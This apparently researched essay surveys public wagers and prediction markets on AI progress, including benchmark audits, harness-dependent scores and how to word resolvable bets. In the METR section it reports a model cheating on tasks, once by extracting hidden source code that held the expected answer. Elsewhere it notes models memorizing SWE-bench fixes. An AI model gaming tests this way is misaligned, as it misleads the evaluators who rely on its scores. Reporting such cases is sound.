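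Barnett and Caplan each staked $500, so the implied probability is 50%. Barnett paid in advance. Caplan grades the exams himself, by the standard he applies to his students, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair exam with an earlier one.

Two months after ChatGPT nearly failed Caplan's midterm, GPT-4 took the same exam. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and a mix of As and Bs by 2029. At first he suspected that the model had learned the answers from his blog. He then gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before, and it got the highest score in the class (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

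On the first exam, GPT-4 earned full marks on two questions about what an assigned author had argued. It got only 3 out of 10 on a question about how licensing affects mechanics' wages, which required basic supply and demand, and 4 out of 10 on one about credit markets. An A started at 60, so a student could earn one with good recall and patchy reasoning. Barnett can therefore win the bet even if the AI doesn't reason like a good economist, although newer models would presumably do much better on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

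Caplan admitted that base rates had failed him, but he didn't concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. His chance on Manifold was 7% in February 2025. Few people now doubt the result, though the deadline is still more than two years away. It is less clear what the result would mean. One of Caplan's readers argued that passing exams has no economic value except to students who want to cheat, and said he would rather bet on AI writing marketing copy or television scripts.

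### Alexander and Vitor on pictures

In June 2022, Alexander predicted that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated instructions. The best one available, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, tended to include the right objects but combine them wrongly. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might appear on the astronaut. A commenter, Vitor, thought that solving this would take something close to full human intelligence. The two bet $100 each, which implies a probability of 50%.

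*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander's account, gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best model would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions, such as a stained glass scene of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. Alexander would win if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If he and his opponent disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

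Three months into the bet, Alexander declared victory, counting three successes among pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran a company that evaluates AI output, asked his staff to check. The staff accepted only one, partly because a basketball was more orange than red, so Alexander withdrew his claim. When Chen's staff tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, they accepted two. Traders on prediction markets had given a 62% chance that Chen would find a winning model by the end of 2023, and some were furious.

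In late 2024, the tester in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found Imagen 3's pictures fairly convincing, but worried that a strict judge might not consider the basketball red enough. Alexander gave the model three out of five on a test from that December, which would have been enough to win. He couldn't reach Chen for a verdict, so he waited. On the final day of the bet, a version of ChatGPT got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

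The rule was lenient because each description needed only one good picture in ten. A model that gets any single picture right 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten tries, and a 77% chance of doing this for three or more of the five descriptions. A model could therefore have won mostly by luck. The model that did win got every description right on its first try, which is much better evidence than the terms required.

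Alexander took the outcome as support for his view that "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns. He and Vitor had never agreed on a test of understanding, so the pictures can't establish that. But they are evidence against Vitor's prediction that the problem would need an entirely different kind of AI.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, had long argued with Yudkowsky about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their views implied different answers, and settled on whether an AI would be capable of winning gold at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. They staked their reputations rather than money, but a bet at 12% would have suited both,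 with Yudkowsky risking $12 to win $88.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. If we take Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, this outcome doubles the odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. A failure would have raised the odds in Christiano's favor by only about 10%, because both men expected a failure.

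Yudkowsky came closer, but he also called the event unlikely. His 16% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.71 on this question, and Christiano's 8% gives 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The result also can't settle whether progress comes in jumps, since steady improvement that both men had underestimated would have led to the same medal.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

Elon Musk said in May 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, challenged him to a $100,000 bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, describe how other people added to the pool within days. Musk's side would win if AI could do at least three of five things:

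1. Watch a film and explain its characters and their motives.
2. Answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
5. Translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, but Musk didn't reply. An offer that nobody accepts doesn't show how likely the other side thinks the outcome is. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either bet or admit that his forecast was a hunch. But they also called $500,000 "chump change" for him, so he had little to gain by answering even if he was certain.

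Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Musk didn't accept that offer either. His date has passed without general agreement that such a system exists, but he lost no money because he never agreed to a bet.

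### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* (December 30, 2024), they agreed on ten tasks, including four of the five from 2022. They left out the fifth, the kitchen task, because they didn't want the bet to depend on robots. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

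Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000/22,000), while Marcus needs only 9%. Marcus may think his chances are higher than that, so the two men sensibly ask readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both have promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so the bet only determines who picks the charities.

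A panel will judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. The judges haven't ruled on any task yet. The table gives a rough estimate of where systems stand in October 2026, and a strict judge would reject several of its favorable verdicts.

| Task | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Probably met, though the jokes are hard to test |
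| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably met |
| Write obituaries up to *New York Times* standards without inventing facts | Unclear, because models still make factual errors |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Partly met, on simpler games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met, if the system checks its citations |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unclear, because the length is now routine but bugs are too |
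| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction | Not met |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not met |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Open to dispute, since people still do much of the work on most AI-assisted discoveries |
| Translate proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close, but success means 20 papers out of 20 |

Three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Brundage can't win without at least one of them, because there are only seven other tasks. His chances may therefore depend on how a few people judge a novel or a screenplay.

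In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related questions, the site's forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of handling novels before 2030, a 90% chance of translating proofs, and a 96% chance of meeting at least three of Marcus's five original conditions by then. They seem to have thought that Marcus would probably win his bet with Brundage but would have lost the one that Musk ignored.

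Marcus will win if AI manages seven tasks, even though AI will then have done nearly everything on the list that an ordinary adult or a working professional can do. One reader thought the prize-level tasks described something beyond AGI and told Marcus that the terms probably favored him.

### Conceding, and what the losers still believed

Barnett conceded the bet almost three years before his first deadline. He explained that any win would probably be on a technicality and not very interesting. One of his opponents accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor."

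Caplan also expected to lose but kept his bet open, which was the better choice financially. Someone with a 12.5% chance of winning an even $500 bet expects to lose 0.875 × $500 − 0.125 × $500, or $375, which is $125 less than paying the full $500 immediately. Caplan also noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe.

Conceding a bet early costs money, so it is good evidence that the loser means it. But Caplan was just as open about his mistake, and in his post he also said how likely he still thought he was to win, which readers could not learn from Barnett's payment. A losing bettor who publishes a new probability gives readers most of what they would learn from a concession. Early claims of victory deserve more suspicion, as Alexander's case shows, because the claimant benefits from a generous reading of the terms.

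Barnett did change his wider view, though mostly for other reasons. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), published three months before he conceded, he gave 2047 as his median date for transformative AI. He defined this as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. Using ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could already reason better than he had thought. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

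In a later comment, Barnett said that over two years his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically changes human life from about 2070 to 2047. A reader told him that losing the bet so early should make him accept that dangerous AI was only a few years away. Barnett replied that impressive software could exist for a long time before transforming the world, because of obstacles such as regulation and war. He already held this view when he made the bet, and none of the bet's seven events could have tested it.

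Caplan changed only some of his views. He called GPT-4 a true exception to his rule about overhyped technologies, but in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he conceded that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. He still scoffed at the idea that it would cause human extinction, and he bet against that again, this time with Colbourn. These views are consistent if exam results are a poor guide to economic effects. But he had offered the D on his exam as evidence that AI was overrated, so the later A should count as evidence against that.

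### New tests for old ones

When an AI passes a test, sceptics often propose a harder one, and their critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. After the surprise on MATH, a reader invited Barnett to replace it with a test that better measured what he had thought MATH measured, but he declined because he didn't know of a good one. Caplan did set a new test, but he used it to check whether the first result was a fluke, and he accepted the outcome.

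Alexander set a harder test for his own side by asking the winning model for a picture of a fox in lipstick holding a red basketball and reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its beak. The model couldn't get it quite right. He argued that the problem was a limit on how much the model could keep track of at once, not a failure to understand, and invited anyone who disagreed to bet on it.

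Marcus kept four of his five original tasks and added six, three of which require work of prize-winning quality. Critics can fairly say that eight out of these ten is a much higher standard than three out of the original five. But he published both lists with dates, and he wrote the second before anyone had shown that AI met the first. Readers can therefore hold him to each list separately, which they can't do with someone who dismisses each test after AI passes it.

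### Which bets get made

The record of public wagers is a poor sample of opinion about AI. The same few people keep appearing in it, and most of them write for an audience. A bet gives a writer something to publish when it starts and when it ends, even if the writer loses. Engineers who disagree privately with a colleague leave no record, and neither do most people whose offers to bet nobody accepts.

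People also choose which bets to take. Caplan's unbroken record had grown to 21 wins by the time of a later post on Econlib, and Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, put it at 24 when the two made their bet. Many of Caplan's wins came from betting that something dramatic would not happen. In 2008, for example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union by 2020, and won by 30 days. A reader of his original post on ChatGPT objected that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will usually be right, but will miss every one that transforms the world.

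Low turnout is also hard to interpret. Barnett was surprised that only two people had accepted his offer, given how badly he had judged the tests. One reader suspected that people who talked about short timelines didn't believe in them. Barnett thought few people had looked closely enough at the tests to see how easy they were. Both explanations could be true, and the number of people who accepted is not enough to test either.

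Optimists' wins can settle sooner than skeptics', so early results overstate the optimists' success. Suppose that in 2022, a hundred pairs of people each bet on whether AI would do a particular thing by 2032, and that half of the predictions will come true, at a steady rate over the decade. After four years, the optimists have won 20 bets. The skeptics can't collect on any until 2032, unless an opponent concedes. Someone who counted only the settled bets would conclude that optimists always win, although they will win only half.

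A fairer count includes only disputes whose deadlines have passed, whoever won. Of those described here, three qualify: Barnett and Besiroglu's 2026 bet, Alexander's bet on pictures, and the Olympiad forecasts. The side that expected more from AI won all three, but the results aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in large models between 2022 and 2025 decided them all.

The outcome of a bet also depends on which tasks it covers. Bettors like written tests because they are easy to score, and AI has improved fastest on tasks that a computer can score. The two physical tasks on Barnett and Besiroglu's list remained unsolved longest. If they had chosen seven tasks like washing dishes, they might well have won.

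## How AI milestones are defined and settled

Even if bettors choose sensible tasks, the test they rely on may change before the bet ends. An audit may find mistakes in it, or its operator may start scoring it differently. By 2026 this had happened to several of the best-known measures of AI. Bettors could have prepared for most of these problems when they wrote their terms.

### Benchmarks that turn out to be faulty

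SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source software. For each problem, a model receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code. It passes if its fix satisfies tests hidden from the model.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never used, so a correct fix with a different name failed. Other problems had tests for features that the description didn't mention.

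About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed ones would score about 84%. The story *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, slightly more than a model would be likely to reach through skill alone, but it came out ten months before the audit.

A model can exceed this limit if it has memorized the answers. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official fix with the correct line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled a feature that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

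OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that researchers working with AI agents judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, some of which had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

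If two people had bet on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and agreed to switch to whatever test OpenAI recommended next, they would have moved to SWE-bench Pro and soon needed another replacement. They could instead have agreed to cancel the bet, or to count only the problems that pass an independent audit. OpenAI's evidence looks solid, since five engineers reviewed each suspect task in the second audit, but bettors shouldn't let a company decide whether a test of its own models is valid.

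### One model with two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The scores were for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations.

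A bet that some model would score 90% in 2026 could therefore be settled either way unless its terms named the harness. With OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. Bettors had some warning, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

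Both scores are valid. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so its score suits a bet on who is ahead. The score obtained with the maker's own tools is better for a bet on whether any AI system can learn these games, because a customer would use the model with those tools.

News reports can easily mix up scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had published the comparison itself. Resolution criteria should therefore name the exact leaderboard and setting, because a resolver who relies on press coverage could make the same mistake.

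### Three answers from one evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how to count attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test instead of doing the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

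The table shows how each way of counting would settle a bet that the horizon is at least 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Result of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

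METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Even under its usual rule, the interval runs from well below 24 hours to well above it. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

The bettors could agree to follow METR's usual rule and pay Yes only if the whole interval lies above 24 hours. But then the doubter could win just because the test has too few long tasks to produce a narrow interval. It would be fairer to cancel the bet if METR calls its estimate unreliable.

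A bettor also needs to know who can influence the source used to settle a bet. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When a company announces its own success

Some contracts require no test and pay out if a company announces that it has achieved AGI. On Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, traders gave OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind each a 10–12% chance of making such an announcement before 2027. The Information reported similar odds for OpenAI on Kalshi and Polymarket.

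Contracts on whether a company will announce AGI are easy to settle, because the resolver only needs to find an official statement. But each company can use its own definition. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as a system that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. A company might announce AGI early for publicity, or avoid the word because an announcement would trigger terms in a business agreement. A Yes resolution would show that the company decided to make the claim, but it would be only weak evidence of what the company's system can do.

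An AI program writes and interprets the rules of the Manifold market, and it has made mistakes. It suggested that Anthropic might define AGI by its "Autonomous Scaling Levels (ASL)", but ASL stands for AI Safety Level and describes safety precautions. In another part of the market, the program accepted an agreement on AI research between any two of eight major powers, then rewrote the title to require both the United States and China, so traders could argue for either outcome if France and Germany signed one.

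Praise for a model can also look like an announcement that it has reached a milestone. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", but ARC Prize wrote in its own post that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

### Definitions with an outdated part

A definition made of several tests is less dependent on any one company, but it can fail if one part becomes obsolete. Metaculus has run a question since 2020 on when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. A single system must do four things:

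1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for convincing chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to.
3. Match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.
4. Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

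The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to organize an equivalent, and the resolver would have to accept it. The SAT condition has also become hard to verify, because developers now train models on so much of the internet that few could show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams.

When a milestone has several parts, its probability can't be higher than that of its least likely part. If three parts are certain and the fourth has a 40% chance, the milestone has a 40% chance, and its forecast date depends mostly on the fourth part. That part may be delayed because nobody runs the test, rather than because AI can't pass it. Metaculus's question on a stronger form of AGI has the same weakness. It requires 90% on APPS, one of the tests on Barnett and Besiroglu's list, but by 2025 developers had stopped reporting APPS scores for most of their best models.

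A good composite question allows a substitute for each part and names someone to approve any substitution. It should also state whether the system has to take the test or only be capable of passing it.

### Leaderboards that change during a contract

Polymarket's contracts on the "best AI model" depend on a leaderboard run by Arena, formerly called LMArena. Users of its site see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* describes a 2025 contract that paid people who had bet on the company whose model had the highest score at noon on August 31, with "style control" off.

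Style control is a statistical adjustment that removes the advantage of long or attractively formatted answers. When Arena introduced it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the rankings and GPT-4o-mini fell. The terms in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* are nearly the same but use the adjusted scores. Different companies could therefore count as "best" in contracts that settled at the same moment.

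Arena also changes how it calculates scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that in July 2025 the company began giving more weight to comparisons between models that appear less often, which made ties in rank more common. On September 17, 13 days before the September check, it began removing votes from users with unusual voting patterns. In May 2026 it started counting votes from a new source and spent about a month adding similar votes from earlier in the spring, warning that some scores might shift slightly.

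These changes may well have improved the rankings, and Arena doesn't report whether any of them changed who came first. But traders who had bet on the old method had no say in the changes, and they can't easily insist on the old method either. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the ranking software is public but the company releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders may be unable to reconstruct the earlier ranking.

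Polymarket's later terms are more careful. Its 2026 contract *Best AI model on August 31?* excludes scores marked "AutoEval". Arena produces these scores for new models by using an AI trained on past human votes until enough people have voted. In Arena's trial, this AI picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over ten points, which isn't accurate enough to separate two nearly tied leaders.

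A very small difference in score could still decide the contract. At one point traders gave Claude Opus 5 a 98% chance of winning, split between its "high" setting (53%) and its "max" setting (45%), so they were betting mainly on the setting. Arena considers models within five points of each other statistically indistinguishable, but the contract breaks ties in rank by unrounded score, and then by alphabetical order of the models' names.

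If Arena's leaderboard shuts down for good, the August contract pays "Other", which would give a windfall to holders of an outcome that traders priced at about 1%. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* falls back on "another resolution source", which the terms don't name, so somebody would have to choose one after traders had already bet. Refunding traders would be fairer in both cases.

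### Who settles the bet

In private bets, a person whom both sides trust often applies the rules. Alexander and Vitor named Gwern to judge their bet on pictures, while Kurzweil and Kapor will rely on a committee. A named judge can settle a question quickly and use common sense, but traders then have to predict the judge's opinions as well as events, as they did on the ZeroPath question. A judge can also die or lose interest before a long bet ends.

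A platform's trained staff and written procedures can't remove ambiguity from a question. The law firm Steptoe describes contracts on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. Trading in them exceeded $47.3 million on Kalshi and $10 million on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as performing. An AI milestone that depends on the word "replace" would be much harder to settle.

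Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to holders of UMA, a crypto token. Its earlier contract on GPT-5 shows how a dispute about an AI model could arise. For a Yes, Polymarket required OpenAI to make the model available to the general public, and private access didn't count. Suppose it had used the same wording for Astra, with the launch day as the deadline. OpenAI announced the model that day but gave it only to a limited set of organizations, with ordinary subscribers to follow over the coming days. The dispute could then proceed as follows:

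1. A trader proposes Yes and cites OpenAI's announcement.
2. Another trader challenges the proposal by putting up a $750 bond, and argues that access for selected organizations is private.
3. After a second challenge, the question goes to UMA holders, who debate it online. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they hold.
4. If they choose No, each No contract pays $1 and each Yes contract pays nothing.

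The correct result under this wording would be No, even though a casual news reader would say OpenAI had released the model.

A real dispute over the company Strategy's sale of bitcoin was less orderly. Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* reports that a trader called willo2 read about the sale in a regulatory filing and bet $527,000 on Yes, at a price implying about a 20% chance. Polymarket then added a clarification that confirmations from outside the contract's time limits wouldn't count. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that the price of Yes fell almost to zero. Traders challenged the proposed outcome of No twice, which sent the dispute to a vote.

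The same problem could affect an AI milestone. If a model passes a test in December and its developer publishes the result in January, a bet that ends on December 31 could be settled for either side. The terms should state whether the event or its confirmation must happen by the deadline.

UMA's voters may also have a financial interest in the answer. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarized by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* quotes a prominent voter known as Scout, who defended the practice by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, but bettors could hire a neutral expert. Polymarket says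 that only 0.21% of its markets reached a vote in a year, which is more reassuring for contracts on prices or election winners than for a vaguely worded question about AI.

### Precision against relevance

Strict criteria leave less for a judge to decide but can miss what the bettors care about. Bettors can stay closer to their real disagreement by using broad criteria, but then they need a judge whom both sides trust.

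Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to replace engineers by some date. If it can, it has a 90% chance of passing a programming test. If it can't, it still has a 40% chance of passing, perhaps because the answers leaked. A contract that pays $1 if AI passes the test should cost 50 cents (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50). If the contract pays out, the chance that AI can replace engineers rises only from 20% to 36% (0.18/0.50).

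Now suppose a judge examines the question directly and is right 85% of the time, whether or not AI can replace engineers. The contract should cost 29 cents, and a Yes would raise the chance that AI can replace engineers to 59%. But if the judge is an enthusiast who would also say Yes in half the cases where it can't, a Yes would raise the chance to only 30%, making the judge less informative than the flawed test.

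| How the bet is settled | Fair price | Chance that AI can replace engineers after a Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Programming test | 50 cents | 36% |
| Reliable judge | 29 cents | 59% |
| Enthusiastic judge | 57 cents | 30% |

Strangers on an exchange usually know little about a judge, so they have good reason to prefer a test. Two colleagues who trust the same expert can bet on a broader question and let that expert judge the outcome. A wager can also combine the two methods by having a judge apply a narrow standard to realistic work.

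### Drafting a question about engineers

Someone who wants to bet on whether AI can replace a software engineer might begin with a benchmark:

> Will an AI model score at least 90% on SWE-bench Pro by December 31, 2028?

This version has a deadline, so a believer can't keep answering "not yet". But about 30% of the tasks are broken, and a model could pass others by remembering published fixes. It could also spend a fortune on each task, or a person could choose the best of its many attempts. A second version uses real work and limits the help:

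> Will an AI system that any company can buy complete at least 80 of 100 software tasks by December 31, 2028? An auditor will draw the tasks from work that engineers at five named companies finished in the previous three months. The AI may cost no more per task than the engineer was paid for the same work. A person may answer up to three questions about each task, but may not write code, edit it or choose between attempts.

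Using recent private tasks prevents a model from relying on memory, as long as the companies keep them secret. The auditor should sample tasks in proportion to the hours they take, rather than giving every task an equal chance of selection. If an engineer spends a week on 20 fixes of 15 minutes each and one project of 35 hours, an AI that can do only the fixes would complete 95% of the tasks but only an eighth of the work.

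The cost ceiling excludes a system that works but is too expensive to replace anyone. It should cover failed attempts and use the price customers pay. Bettors also need to consider the test conditions when they set it. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost about $26,000 and 99.9% in one that cost about $19,000, so a $20,000 limit would have excluded only the first. The limit on human help prevents a skilled person from doing the difficult part but allows the questions an engineer would normally ask.

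The second version doesn't define "complete" or compare the AI with the people it might replace. It also depends on five companies cooperating for years. A third version deals with these problems:

> This bet is on whether an AI system on sale by December 31, 2028 will do software tasks about as well as the engineers who originally did them. The limits on cost and human help stay the same, but the auditor draws 400 tasks. Three outside engineers review each solution without knowing who wrote it, and a majority decides whether to accept it. Solutions that exploit a test instead of doing the task count as failures. The Yes side wins if the AI's acceptance rate is no more than five percentage points below the human rate. Both sides pay for the trial in advance, and it must finish by March 31, 2029. If a company withdraws, the auditor replaces it from a reserve list. If fewer than three companies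 remain, or the trial doesn't finish, the bettors get their stakes back.

Blind review stops reviewers from favoring or marking down a solution because an AI wrote it. The auditor should also remove comments and formatting that might identify the author. The review should include human solutions because reviewers reject some of those too, so an absolute standard of 80% could be stricter than the one engineers meet.

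The larger sample reduces the role of luck. Suppose reviewers would accept 80% of solutions from both the AI and the engineers in the long run. The AI would still score more than five points below the engineers, and lose, about 19% of the time with 100 independent tasks, but about 4% of the time with 400. The refund prevents a doubter from winning by persuading companies to withdraw.

This protection is expensive. If each review takes half an hour and reviewers earn $100 an hour, reviewing 800 solutions three times each would cost $120,000, six times the stakes in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. Few private bettors would pay that much, which helps explain why they so often choose a public benchmark despite its faults.

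Even the third version tests only work that somebody has already defined. It leaves out deciding what to build, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much harder to automate. A Yes resolution also wouldn't mean that companies employ fewer engineers.

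## Public wagers on jobs and the economy

Even an ideal test of whether AI can do an engineer's work wouldn't show what firms would do with an AI that passed. Some bettors therefore bet instead on official statistics, such as unemployment or national output. An optimist wins a bet like this only if AI becomes capable enough, firms adopt it in time, and the economy responds in a way that changes the chosen statistic. If the statistic doesn't change, the result alone can't show which of these conditions wasn't met.

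### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would "not meaningfully disrupt the economy" within three years. The payment date was February 14, 2029, according to a passage from deBoer that a reader quoted on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes deBoer's complaint that everyone had lost their minds about AI. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes a passage in which deBoer says he chose economic statistics because people can measure them. He thought terms like AGI were so vague that enthusiasts could keep changing the criteria forever.

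DeBoer's offer lists 17 conditions of a "normal" economy, and he would win only if all of them held on the final day. On Manifold, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the list, and *Will the US economy still be "normal"* lets traders bet on each condition separately. The table shows the prices on April 19, 2026. Changes are measured from February 2026, and BLS is the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

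| Subject | Condition | Price of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| Jobs | At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labor force | 87% |
| Jobs | No single BLS occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Jobs | Professional and business services employment is down by at most 35% | 87% |
| Jobs | Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by at most 45% | 85% |
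| Output | Real GDP has changed by between −30% and +35% | 86% |
| Output | Productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| Companies and prices | The S&P 500 share index has changed by between −60% and +225% | 87% |
| Companies and prices | Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Companies and prices | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
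| Companies and prices | The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Pay and inequality | The real median wage in computer and mathematical jobs is down by at most 60% | 92% |
| Pay and inequality | Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school education | 87% |
| Pay and inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equality) to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |
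| Pay and inequality | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Pay and inequality | The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Pay and inequality | Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

Most of these limits are extremely wide. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment of 17% in 2029 would match that prediction and still satisfy deBoer's condition. A commenter on Kling's post who appears to be deBoer explained that he had trouble finding limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break. Unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier, in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, wrongly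 dates that figure to the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment peaked at about 10%.

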